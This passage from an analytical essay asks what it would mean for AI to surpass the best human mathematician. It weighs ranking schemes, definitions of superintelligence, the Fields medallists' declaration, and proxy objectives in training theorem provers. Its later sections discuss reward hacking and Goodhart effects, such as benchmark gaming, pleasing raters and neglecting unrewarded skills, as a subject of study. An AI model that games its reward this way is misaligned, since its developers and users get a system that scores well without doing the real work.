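It might take a long time to find out whether AI systems can build important theories. According to the title of another part of Sanderson's interview, verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. Weyl took 11 years to find the right use for his gauge fields, and Ramanujan's conjecture about the size of his coefficients went unproved for 58 years. If a model had proposed an equally good definition or conjecture in October 2026, mathematicians might not have recognised it by November. By contrast, the Lean community took one day to reach a verdict on proofs. The lack of a famous AI theory in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that AI systems can't build one, though it gives no reason to believe that they can.

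### The changing verdicts of mathematicians

Opinions about AI went out of date quickly during the year. In January Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto judged that the models could handle problems at about contest level, and Alberto says that judgement was obsolete by May. In February Litt told Howlett that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models in the first round of First Proof, which was about right.

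People also looked for different things in AI's results. *Requiem for a Field?*, a July blog post, responded to Jacob Tsimerman's pessimism about human mathematicians. Its writer had no interest in the kind of problem-solving Tsimerman specialises in and couldn't say whether machines would soon win at it, but had not yet seen AI do anything "new and important that I would care about". Someone who cares mostly about Tsimerman's kind of work could have been alarmed by the same results.

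On 12 August Gowers wrote that AI models still didn't seem to be better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics. He reasoned that they are much faster than people, so if they were also better at everything, there would be "much more of a flood of results". He expected this to change, and warned that his post might soon be interesting only as a record of early August.

In October OpenAI released hundreds of papers. Gowers's argument no longer works as it did in August, because AI has now produced something like a flood of results. But this doesn't show that he was wrong, or that the models are now better at everything. A machine that is fast and excellent at solving problems would produce a flood of results even if it explained them badly and never framed an interesting conjecture. The October release fits that description fairly well, since Manderscheid says human mathematicians can't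 understand most of the papers.

Borcherds went further than Gowers. In October he told Berkeley's student newspaper that if progress continued at its current rate, AI would surpass human mathematicians at everything within a few years (Mint's *US Berkeley prof. stops grading students' homework over AI use* quotes the interview). In a podcast published in early November, before the Riemann proof, he said that AI was already better than him at everything, including research and teaching.

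If that is literally true of all five dimensions, the machine dominates Borcherds and ranks above him under any positive weighting, so nobody has to decide how to weigh a theorem against an explanation.

But in the same podcast, Borcherds said he could still do some things better than AI, although he didn't expect this to last long. He thought AI remained weak at developing completely new theories by itself. Theory-building is one of his strengths, and he is famous partly for inventing vertex algebras, a kind of algebraic object. If he is still ahead in theory-building, AI doesn't dominate him, however far ahead it is in everything else.

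Suppose the machine leads Borcherds by two marks in each of the other four skills and trails him by four marks in theory-building, and that the marks share a unit. With equal weights, the machine is ahead by four marks. If theory-building counts three times as much as each other skill, Borcherds is ahead by four. Most people would probably still rank the machine first, but that ranking depends on how they weight the skills.

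Borcherds is also only one mathematician. He took the news calmly because there had always been people better than him, and said there were now n plus one of them instead of n. A machine better than Borcherds may not be better than any of those n people. Among the invented mathematicians, a machine with marks of 10, 10, 5, 7 and 5 would dominate A, but B and C would still be better at conjecture.

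## What surpassing the best human can mean

A machine that dominates A has surpassed the best mathematician only if A is the best, which the table of marks doesn't establish. Chess players had no such difficulty in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 over six games (Haggstrom 2026, *On chess and mathematics*). Both sides accepted the same rules, every game had a result, and the world champion was the obvious opponent. The New York Review of Books quotes Kasparov as calling it "my luck (perhaps my bad luck)" to be champion in the years when computers overtook people. Mathematics has no world champion, so no mathematician could have been in his position.

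Chess players have different strengths too. One may know more openings while another is better at endgames. But each skill counts for as much as it helps to win games, so nobody has to decide how to weigh one against the other. Mathematicians have no overall result like this for weighing a theorem against an explanation.

### How far the chess analogy goes

Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that on 7 September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster announced results about fluids that he and Levent Alpöge had obtained with the help of AI, and called them a "Deep Blue-Kasparov moment". Because Buckmaster was working with AI, not competing against it as Kasparov competed against Deep Blue, the results are better evidence that people and machines can do remarkable things together than that a machine has beaten the best person.

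The chess analogy still fits problem-solving and proof technique quite well. Haggstrom, a mathematician and Swedish national master at chess, sees the same kind of thinking in both. Players and mathematicians combine systematic work with occasional creativity, and need rules of thumb to search a vast number of mostly irrelevant possibilities. Both activities also have clear rules. Jacob Tsimerman told Quanta Magazine that mathematics may be about truth and beauty from a distance, but "when you're zoomed in, you just want to win." When several people are trying to prove the same conjecture, Lean can check their proofs, and the first to finish wins.

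In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) reject the claim that AI has "solved" mathematics. They think it depends on two false assumptions, that AI really solved a problem and that mathematics is only about solving problems. Some people had suggested that mathematicians should keep playing, as chess players did, because the point of a game isn't only to win. De Toffoli and Duede think this suggestion concedes too much.

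De Toffoli and Duede reject the first because they think a solution needs a proof that is both logically valid and intelligible to mathematicians. A Lean proof guarantees validity but may not give anyone an idea they can use. This argument depends partly on what "solve" means. Someone could reply that OpenAI's model answered a question about the Navier–Stokes equations that no human had answered, whether or not we call that solving it. But if De Toffoli and Duede are right, a machine's mark for problem-solving depends partly on its exposition, so the two columns aren't as separate as they look.

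Their objection to the second assumption, that mathematicians also do other kinds of work, holds whatever "solve" means.

Even in chess, the top place doesn't always belong to one person. In correspondence chess, players can take days over a move and may consult computers. Haggstrom describes how one of the 17 players in the 2022 world championship died during the tournament, and the ten opponents he was still playing each received a win. The other 126 games were draws, so those ten shared first place. By tournament score, anyone who did better than one of them would have done better than all ten. A, B and C aren't tied like this, because all three are maximal and none is greatest, so a machine can overtake one without overtaking the other two.

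### One machine and several verdicts

Suppose a company builds a machine, M, that is superb at solving problems, adequate at conjecture and poor at everything else. Noam Brown of OpenAI described his company's work in rather similar terms in August 2026. The Algorithmic Bridge quoted him as saying that Astra wasn't "building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures".

| | Problem-solving | Proof technique | Conjecture | Theory-building | Exposition |
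|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| M | 10 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Best human standing | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

Whether M has surpassed the best human depends on what "surpass" means.

| Reading of "surpass" | M against A | M against B | M against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher total, equal weights | Wins 31–30 | Loses 31–32 | Loses 31–33 |
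| Higher total, problem-solving and technique doubled | Wins 51–47 | Wins 51–45 | Wins 51–42 |
| Ahead on a majority of dimensions | Wins 3–2 | Loses 2–3 | Loses 2–3 |
| Dominance | No | No | No |

The company could truthfully announce that M beats every mathematician in the table, provided it mentions the weighting. M would still come first if problem-solving and technique each counted only 1.2 times as much as the other skills. A critic who doubles the other three skills instead gets 42 for M, 43 for A, 51 for B and 57 for C, and can announce just as truthfully that M is the worst of the four.

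Ranking by who is better on most dimensions gives no clearer answer. By this rule, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so none of them is clearly the best one for M to surpass. Adding M creates another cycle, because M beats A, A beats B and B beats M.

Dominance gives the company a clear but discouraging answer. M doesn't dominate even D, the weaker mathematician with marks of 6, 7, 3, 5 and 4, because D is better at theory-building and exposition. The company can still say, without weighting the dimensions, that M exceeds the best human on two of the five, problem-solving and technique.

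### Beating everyone at everything

The last row of the table of marks describes an imaginary mathematician who solves problems as well as A, makes conjectures as well as B and explains as well as C. A machine that beats every real mathematician on every dimension would also beat this composite, because each of the composite's marks is taken from a real mathematician.

Being strictly ahead of every mathematician on every dimension is the same standard as being strictly ahead of the composite on every dimension, for any finite group of mathematicians. The composite's mark on each dimension is the highest that any mathematician in the group has. A machine that is ahead of every mathematician on every dimension is ahead of whoever has that mark, so it is also ahead of the composite. Conversely, a machine that is ahead of the composite on every dimension is ahead of everyone, because no mathematician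 has a higher mark than the composite on any dimension.

The word "strictly" matters because a machine with exactly the composite's marks of 9, 8, 9, 9 and 8 dominates A, B and C but only ties with the composite.

Strictly beating everyone is also impossible wherever people already do as well as anyone could. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat another perfect player. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, allows for this by requiring a superintelligence to be either much better than all humans or optimal in each domain. A definition in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) handles it differently. It requires a superhuman machine to outperform a representative human player in at least one game and never to be outperformed by that player, which is dominance with games as the dimensions. (It also requires experts to judge the machine's play at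 least average in every game.)

The composite is a very demanding standard. Another machine, N, has marks of 8, 7, 8, 7 and 7, and trails the composite on all five dimensions. Yet its total is 37, well above C's 33, and it beats each of A, B and C on a majority of dimensions. Its total also stays higher than each of theirs under every weighting that counts each dimension between once and twice, the range the committee accepted earlier. Many people would call N a better mathematician than A, B or C, and it would be odd to deny this because N isn't the best on any dimension.

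The human composite becomes harder to beat as we divide the work more finely. Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that some mathematicians are far better than him overall, although he has proved theorems that they probably couldn't have proved in the same time. He also pointed out that each problem in the benchmarks under discussion had been solved by at least one human. If we treat each problem as its own dimension, the composite gets full marks on such a benchmark, even if no single person would come close.

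### Who competes, for how long and at what cost

Whichever meaning of "surpass" we choose, the result can also depend on whether the machine competes against one person or a team. If A, B and C collaborate and each does only what they do best, the team has the same marks as the composite, so it's much harder to beat than any one member. A real team may do worse than the composite because of difficulties in communication, or better because discussion helps its members.

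Humanity can be more likely to solve a problem than an AI system that outperforms every individual mathematician, even if the mathematicians don't collaborate. The Manifold forecasting question *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems* compares the chance that an AI system solves a typical open conjecture with the chance that "a human mathematician" does so in the same time. Suppose the AI system's chance is 50 per cent, and each of 100 mathematicians has an independent 1 per cent chance. The system is fifty times as likely to succeed as any one of them, but the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

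A machine can also be a team of agents. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes. If all of them had run for the whole 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours in total, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. Comparing them with one mathematician working for 88 hours favors the machine, though this may not matter to someone who only wants the theorem.

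Whether a machine outperforms a mathematician can depend on how much time both are given. Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), noted that olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Suppose a machine solves half of a set of research problems within a day but makes no further progress, while a mathematician solves none of them in a day but 80 per cent within two years. The machine would win a one-day contest but lose a two-year one.

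Another possibility is to compare AI and mathematicians on the same budget. In March 2025 Tamay Besiroglu bet Litt that by March 2030 AI models would be able to write number theory papers good enough for *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, for at most $100,000 of computing each. In a comment on *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu 2025), Litt explains that $100,000 was a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce such a paper. OpenAI put the cost of its Navier–Stokes result in the "millions of dollars", which would be far over that limit. Litt had given Besiroglu odds of 3 to 1, but by February 2026 he said he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

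The bet also raises the question of whether to judge a machine by its typical work or its best. Litt understood the bet to be about a repeatable ability, but he added that a single autonomous proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis should probably count. Mathematicians usually judge each other by their best work, and Ramanujan's failed attempts don't count against him. Judging machines the same way is reasonable for proofs, since Lean can discard a thousand failed attempts and keep the one that works. Lean can't pick the best of a thousand explanations, so a machine's typical performance matters more for exposition.

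Litt's exception required the AI to work autonomously. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 doesn't clearly qualify, because Alpöge says he set the direction of the research. OpenAI reports that the group of agents that resolved Navier–Stokes also had some guidance, through follow-up prompts based on their own intermediate results.

A machine that nobody could beat might still do better with a human partner, even if it didn't need one. In their slides, Yang, Mulat and Chen distinguish two kinds of mathematical superintelligence. With the first kind, the machine is better than people, but people working with the machine are better still. With the second, people have nothing to add. If M and C worked together and each did what they were better at, their marks would be 10, 10, 7, 9 and 8, so M would benefit a great deal from C's help.

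### Definitions in use

The statistician I. J. Good (1966) gave one of the oldest definitions, calling a machine ultraintelligent if it could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Applied to mathematics, this is the composite standard with a margin added, and both M and N fail it. Good argued that such a machine could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". But this argument relies only on skill at designing machines, so a machine that excelled at that but was bad at exposition could start the same process without being ultraintelligent.

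Nick Bostrom, as quoted by Wikipedia, defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This standard is slightly weaker than Good's because the machine can fall short in a few domains. If the domains are the five kinds of mathematical work, M still fails to meet it, since it trails the best human in three of them. If mathematics is a single domain, we need to weight the five kinds to tell whether M is ahead. A superintelligence might even be bad at mathematics if "virtually all" allows one exception.

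*From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets a higher bar for the human comparison, reserving the term "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. This definition avoids having to find the best individual, but a machine could be better than every mathematician alive and still not qualify.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) offers a more detailed scheme, which grades systems by performance and breadth of ability. The upper grades start at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a system at the top grade, "superhuman", outperforms all humans. The paper's table, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), gives the top grade to Stockfish, a later chess program, but puts Deep Blue one grade lower,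 even though it had beaten the world champion in a match.

Percentiles work well for chess because players are already ranked. For mathematics as a whole, M's percentile depends on how we weight the skills. We could instead give M a separate percentile for each skill, but it would then be superhuman at two and worse than everyone at two others. The scheme's measure of breadth doesn't help much either, because M is somewhere between "narrow" and "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the measure for allowing only those two categories.

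Company definitions can be much vaguer. Harmonic, which raised $75 million to build "mathematical superintelligence", defines it as AI with mathematical capabilities "superior to that of humans". Harmonic doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities. M would meet this definition if only proofs counted, but not if explanations counted too.

Forecasters have to define "better" more carefully because someone eventually has to judge whether they were right. Litt (2025), in *AI outperforms humans in all mathematical research areas by 2028?*, asked whether AI would have an absolute advantage over human mathematicians in all areas of research, explicitly including definitions and conjectures. But his criterion for a yes was that publicly available AI tools "outperform most professional mathematicians (e.g. me)". AI could therefore meet the criterion without being better than the best mathematician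 at anything.

"Most" is also ambiguous. N is better than two of the three mathematicians at each kind of work, so it outperforms most of them at everything if each kind is judged separately. But it doesn't outperform any one mathematician at everything, because A is better at problem-solving, B at conjecture and C at theory-building. Litt will settle the question by his own judgement, which is probably wiser than trying to write a rule for every case like this.

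### Which humans?

The same difficulty arises for a machine that is only meant to equal people. Christian Szegedy, an AI researcher, predicted a "human level mathematical reasoning engine" within a decade. In Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, Michael Harris asked whether there is exactly one human level. He recalled the Leibniz Prize, which Edward Fredkin's foundation established in 1983. It offered $100,000 for a theorem in which a computer played a major role and which was good enough to be a candidate for a major prize, or even a Fields Medal. If that is the human level, Harris observed, nearly all mathematicians fall below it. He nevertheless thought Szegedy must have meant an engine that could equal and then defeat Fields medallists, much as IBM had aimed to do with the world chess champion.

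Harris also discussed a challenge from his colleague Jean-Michel Kantor, who doubted that a computer could come up with the Poincaré conjecture, even without proving it. The conjecture says that if every loop in a finite three-dimensional space without edges can shrink to a point, then the space is, apart from stretching and bending, the three-dimensional version of a sphere's surface. Henri Poincaré reached this question after years of studying how to tell such spaces apart. In 1892 he found that a method that worked for surfaces failed in three dimensions.

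A fair version of this challenge would be hard to arrange in 2026, because AI models have been trained on text about the conjecture. Harris imagined an artificial topologist that reads only what Poincaré was reading and writing, to see which would reach the conjecture first. It would also have to be free to make mistakes, which an examiner who marked only for correct proofs would penalize. Poincaré's papers on topology contain many errors, and his translator John Stillwell left the serious ones in the text because they had stimulated Poincaré's later ideas.

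## What happens when one dimension becomes the objective

A company that trains a machine to surpass the best mathematician must decide what to reward. Training requires a score that a computer can calculate repeatedly, and nobody knows how to calculate how good a mathematician is. Solved problems and checked proofs are the obvious choice because they are much easier to count than good definitions or clear explanations.

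Whatever the company counts is a proxy, a measurable quantity that it rewards in place of the thing it wants. Proxies tend to become less reliable when people aim at them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, and Marilyn Strathern later extended the law to any measure that people make their target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to AI benchmarks, whose scores become less informative if developers train on the test questions, publish only their best results, or tune a model to please its raters.

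Kit Yates of the University of Bath gives a mathematical example in Live Science. If a university counted theorems, a machine could raise the count forever by proving that the square of any number divisible by 2 is divisible by 4, then that the square of any number divisible by 3 is divisible by 9, and so on.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of Goodhart's law, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Olympiad scores can illustrate all four. The top scorers are partly lucky, so selecting them also selects for luck (regressional). Scores predict research performance among people, but the link may fail for a machine unlike any past contestant (extremal). Drilling a pupil on old questions may raise her score without making her a better researcher (causal). A pupil who steals the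 questions can get full marks without being able to solve any of them (adversarial).

### What a proof checker rewards

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to write proofs. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Lean is a natural source of rewards. In the simplest version, a proof earns 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if it doesn't.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a finer version that rewards individual tactics, the commands that carry out steps of a proof. It explains these rewards by giving each unfinished proof a value, the probability that it will become a valid proof. The value rises to 1 if the proof succeeds and drops to 0 at the first error, on the assumption that no later step can repair it.

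Suppose a model is rewarded only for proofs that Lean accepts, and it thinks of a definition that would help with fifty other theorems. The definition adds to the reward directly only by making the model more likely to finish the current proof. If the other theorems are also in the training set and the model can reuse the definition, theory-building earns some reward indirectly. But a clear explanation earns nothing, because Lean ignores comments written for human readers.

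The human reviewers of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, have broader standards. According to *ProofJudge* (2026), they look at whether a result is general enough, how the proof is structured and, most importantly, whether it breaks into parts that other people can reuse. AI-written proofs often fall short here. As valid proofs become easier to generate, reviewers have more of this work to do.

Proofs in ordinary language have a similar problem. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for correctness may learn to write safe, verbose proofs that imitate known ones, and stop looking for shorter and cleverer arguments. Rewarding originality is difficult because a computer would have to compare each proof with every existing one. Rewarding proofs merely for looking different could favour ones that are longer or wrong.

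### Rewarding better proofs

One remedy is to measure the quality of proofs and reward that too. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tried several measures, including the number of steps in a Lean proof and how powerful its commands were, but found no obvious improvement. These measures are also doubtful proxies for a good explanation. A single powerful command can replace dozens of manual steps, which makes a proof shorter but may leave the reader with less idea of why it works.

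Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, measured proof quality without training on it. They gave 13 leading models 382 competition problems and compared the correct solutions on conciseness, freedom from heavy calculation, simplicity, variety of methods, and ability to use a requested method. They measured conciseness by having an AI model shorten each proof as much as possible without changing the argument, then checking how much of the text it had removed.

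The first four measures were only weakly related to accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.2 and 0.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 60.7 per cent of the problems right, but its proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary. The three most accurate models took the top place on four of the five measures, but accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the other models' proofs.

Asking models for better style sometimes made their mathematics worse. A strong request for brevity lowered the typical model's accuracy by 10.9 percentage points, because models skipped essential steps or asserted them without proof. Models trained to be brief, rather than instructed to be, might not have the same problem.

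Rewarding style without checking correctness would be worse still. When Petrov and colleagues included wrong solutions in the comparison, Step 3.5 Flash moved to first place for avoiding heavy calculation, although it solved only about a third of the problems. Its wrong solutions often had little calculation because they were vague.

Even among correct proofs, it isn't clear what to reward. Petrov and colleagues point out that an expert may want a compressed argument while a beginner needs the details. Rewarding conciseness therefore also means choosing which readers the machine will serve.

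### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao and Pierre Deligne, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes result three days earlier. Within a week the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures. Its central claim is that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

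1. The main goal of mathematics is understanding.
2. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new understanding.
3. AI systems can solve such problems without producing the understanding that used to come with a solution.
4. AI companies use solved problems as a benchmark and compete to produce them quickly.

The medallists conclude that the companies' goals are severely misaligned with those of mathematicians, and that mass-producing answers could damage the field.

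Few mathematicians would reject the first premise, which is close to Thurston's view. Peter Scholze, one of the signatories, made the same point when he endorsed an earlier declaration, according to the IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind also accepts the premise but argues that what counts as understanding changes over time. His examples include the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. But the mathematicians who worked on that proof understood parts of it, so it isn't a close precedent for a proof that no human has understood at all.

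The second premise may overstate how well the old system worked. Bessis says the hard part of his most innovative paper was finding the right definitions, after which the theorems were fairly easy. He never submitted it to a journal, partly because he wanted to finish a more tedious paper that settled a classical conjecture and permanently raised his status. He calls the David Bessis who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the David Bessis who wrote the definitions, whom he considers the better mathematician. So the profession was already rewarding the proxy. But his solution relied on one of those definitions, so in this case the solved problem came with a new idea.

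The third premise is the most disputed. Even an answer without an explanation can help people understand something. Once OpenAI's model had refuted Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, mathematicians could stop trying to prove it and study the arrangements that disproved it. Nguyen adds that it may take a "village of mathematicians" to interpret a proof by AI, as it does with some human proofs. The medallists reply that this work takes time and needs willing people, while results arrive increasingly fast. The declaration gives no measurements to support this prediction about how mathematicians will cope.

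Machines may also learn to explain their results. If every new proof came with a good textbook chapter, much of the third premise would be false. The medallists themselves say that AI could improve and speed up genuine understanding. But if a company measures success by the number of problems solved, a proof counts in full before anyone has explained it.

People also learn from problems they fail to solve. Gowers's *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) opens with his attempt, at about 11, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He started by taking the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6. He found that taking differences n times for nth powers always gives the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The attempt would have scored zero as a proof, but reading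 someone else's solution might not have taught him the same thing.

As for the fourth premise, a company may care about mathematics mainly as a test of general reasoning. Solved problems might then be a reasonable proxy for what the company wants, and any harm to mathematics would be a side effect, though no less serious for mathematicians.

### When a partial objective does harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves what happens, under certain assumptions, when a machine maximises only some of the things people want. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state s of the world is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot maximises the proxy it is given, which depends on fewer than L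 of the attributes and rises with each of those.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and get a higher score.

This isn't always a disaster, since the lowest value might be tolerable. Their second theorem, which covers worse cases, assumes roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, for any level of utility, maximising an incomplete proxy eventually takes the person below it if a neglected attribute can fall far enough. If the assumption fails, at least one incomplete proxy avoids this result.

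Suppose a machine has 30 units of effort to divide among the five kinds of mathematical work, and the value of its work is the sum of the square roots of the five amounts, so each extra unit on the same skill adds less. An even split gives 5 × √6, or about 12.2. If the company rewards only problem-solving and proof technique, the machine puts 15 units into each and nothing into the rest, for a value of 2 × √15, or about 7.7. The three neglected skills fall to their minimum, as in the first theorem. The second theorem's unlimited loss can't happen here, because effort can't go below zero.

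Most of the damage comes late. If we start from the even split and move one unit from each neglected skill to the other two, the value falls by only 0.06. Moving the last unit from each lowers it by 2.6. A company could therefore see almost no harm from a narrow objective until the machine had nearly lost the other skills.

The harm depends on a trade-off between skills. Suppose instead that each unit spent on one skill also counts as a tenth of a unit for each of the others, as when writing proofs makes someone better at explaining them. The even split then gives 14.5 and the narrow one 13.3, so the gap shrinks from 4.5 to 1.2. If every unit counted fully for all five skills, the gap would disappear.

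More effort can also make up for dividing it badly. With 75 units of effort, the narrow objective again produces a value of 12.2, the same as 30 units divided evenly. So a machine trained only on proofs may keep getting more useful as companies spend more on it, even though the same spending could have achieved more.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use a similar model, based on 1991 work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. Their machine is driven partly by the reward and partly by what its designers really want. If each counts for half in the example, the machine spends about 10.9 units on each rewarded skill and 2.7 on each of the others, for a value of 11.6, so the loss is much smaller. They conclude that some neglect of unmeasured qualities is inevitable, but they assume that effort on one quality never improves another.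 The conclusion is less secure if mathematical skills support each other.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to stop the robot from changing the attributes that the proxy leaves out. The other is to keep updating the proxy so that it rewards whatever would currently add the most utility for the resources used. In the example, once the machine has spent 15 units on problem-solving, another unit of problem-solving adds about 0.13 to utility, while the first unit of exposition adds 1. The company should therefore start rewarding exposition, though somebody still has to measure it. Updating the proxy in this way resembles Tao's idea that a field should change what it values most as it develops.

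### Proxies that can't be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to maximise a proxy. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of behaviours in the opposite order to the true reward. In one of their examples, a robot should clean three equally important rooms. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen never reverses the true order. A proxy that rewards only the attic does, because cleaning that one room scores higher than cleaning the other two.

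Under the original theorem, any finite set of options has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrected the theorem in 2026, adding an exception for options that lie along a single line. In that case, a proxy that isn't constant must either match the true order completely or reverse it.

Suppose the true value of A, B, C and the machine M is the equal-weight total of their marks, which is 30 for A, 32 for B, 33 for C and 31 for M. Adding only conjecture and exposition gives 7, 15, 15 and 8. This is a safe proxy because it ties B with C and otherwise keeps the true order, so choosing a worse member of this group never raises it. Adding only problem-solving and technique gives 17, 13, 9 and 20, which is unsafe because it puts C last instead of first.

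However, a company can train machines other than these four. A machine with 10 for conjecture and exposition and 0 for everything else would have the highest proxy score, 20, but the lowest total. Even without new machines, the proxy and the total can disagree if chance is allowed. A machine that worked like C nine times out of ten and like A otherwise would average 32.7 in total, which is better than B, but its average proxy score would be 14.2, which is worse than B's 15. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if a machine can use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does (unless the true reward is itself constant).

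They admit that their definition is strict, perhaps too strict. A hackable proxy doesn't always lead to bad behaviour, because the machine may never find the options that the proxy ranks wrongly. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a milder test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this test, a proxy is hackable only if it is correlated with the true reward under some reference policy and maximising it gives a worse true result than that policy. If we ignore the correlation requirement, moving from A's profile to M's doesn't count as hacking, since the total rises from 30 to 31, but moving from B's to M's does.

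The amount of optimisation also matters. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results about a proxy that equals the true goal plus an error. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, choosing options with higher proxy scores keeps helping. If extreme errors are more common, the benefit can vanish, and further optimisation can do harm. For example, if a company uses an AI judge to pick the best of a million explanations, the winner might be the one the judge overrates most.

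### Is a single reward enough?

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in "Reward is enough" (2021) that all the abilities associated with intelligence can arise from maximising a single reward. This suggests a defence of training on proofs. A machine that has to prove harder and harder theorems may need to build theories, as Deligne needed Grothendieck's, so its developers wouldn't have to reward theory-building separately. The defence is weaker for exposition, because thousands of agents working on one problem would have to explain things to each other but wouldn't have to make those explanations understandable to people.

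Silver and colleagues also said that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that some of the best trade-offs never come first under any weighted sum. The all-rounder with marks of 5 and 5 was an example, since one of the two specialists beat her whatever the weights. This is a good objection to weighted sums, but multiplying the marks also gives a single number, and that product ranked her first.

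Vamplew and colleagues' point about changing goals applies to any single number. A total doesn't show a machine which part of its work earned the reward. If its users start to care more about explanation, the machine has to learn again from new totals. With a separate reward for each dimension, it can learn to pursue several goals at once and switch when people's needs change. They still agree that a single reward is enough for some abilities, such as imitation.

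### Objectives that need no single ordering

A company could instead choose an objective that doesn't rely on one agreed weighting. Suppose it is comparing M, whose marks are 10, 10, 6, 3 and 2, with a machine that has C's marks of 5, 4, 7, 9 and 8. In the formulas, xᵢ and yᵢ are two candidates' marks on dimension i.

| Objective | Formula | M or C? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum on each dimension | xᵢ ≥ mᵢ for every i | C, if every minimum is 4 |
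| Smallest worst shortfall from a reference profile r | Minimise the largest rᵢ − xᵢ | C, by 4 to 6 |
| Improvement under every weighting in a set W | Σwᵢxᵢ > Σwᵢyᵢ for every w in W | Neither |
| Menu of undominated options | Keep x unless some y dominates it | Both stay on the menu |

With a minimum on each dimension, M fails on theory-building and exposition, and C only just passes on technique. The company can then maximise whatever it likes among the machines that pass. In the 30-unit example, requiring at least 3 units for each skill and putting the rest into problem-solving and technique gives 11.7, which recovers most of the loss. But somebody has to choose the minimums, and a machine gets no credit for raising its exposition from adequate to brilliant.

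The second objective scores a machine only by its largest shortfall from a reference profile. If that profile is the best human standing on each dimension (9, 8, 9, 9 and 8), M's largest shortfall is 6 and C's is 4. M is 6 behind in both theory-building and exposition, so improving only one of them would not improve its score. This objective also produces a single score and a complete ranking. It does not require agreed weights, but it does require an agreed reference profile, which determines much of what the weights would otherwise determine.

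For the third objective, suppose the company lets each weight vary between one and two, as the committee did when it used a set of scores. M leads C by 11 marks on the first two dimensions and trails by 13 on the others, so either can win depending on the weights, and the rule can't choose between them. It would, however, replace M with N, the all-rounder with marks of 8, 7, 8, 7 and 7, because N scores at least one mark higher under every weighting in the range. The rule also blocks many reasonable changes. If an update raised M's exposition by three marks and lowered its problem-solving by two, the company would have to reject it, because M's total would fall when problem-solving had a weight of two and exposition a weight of one.

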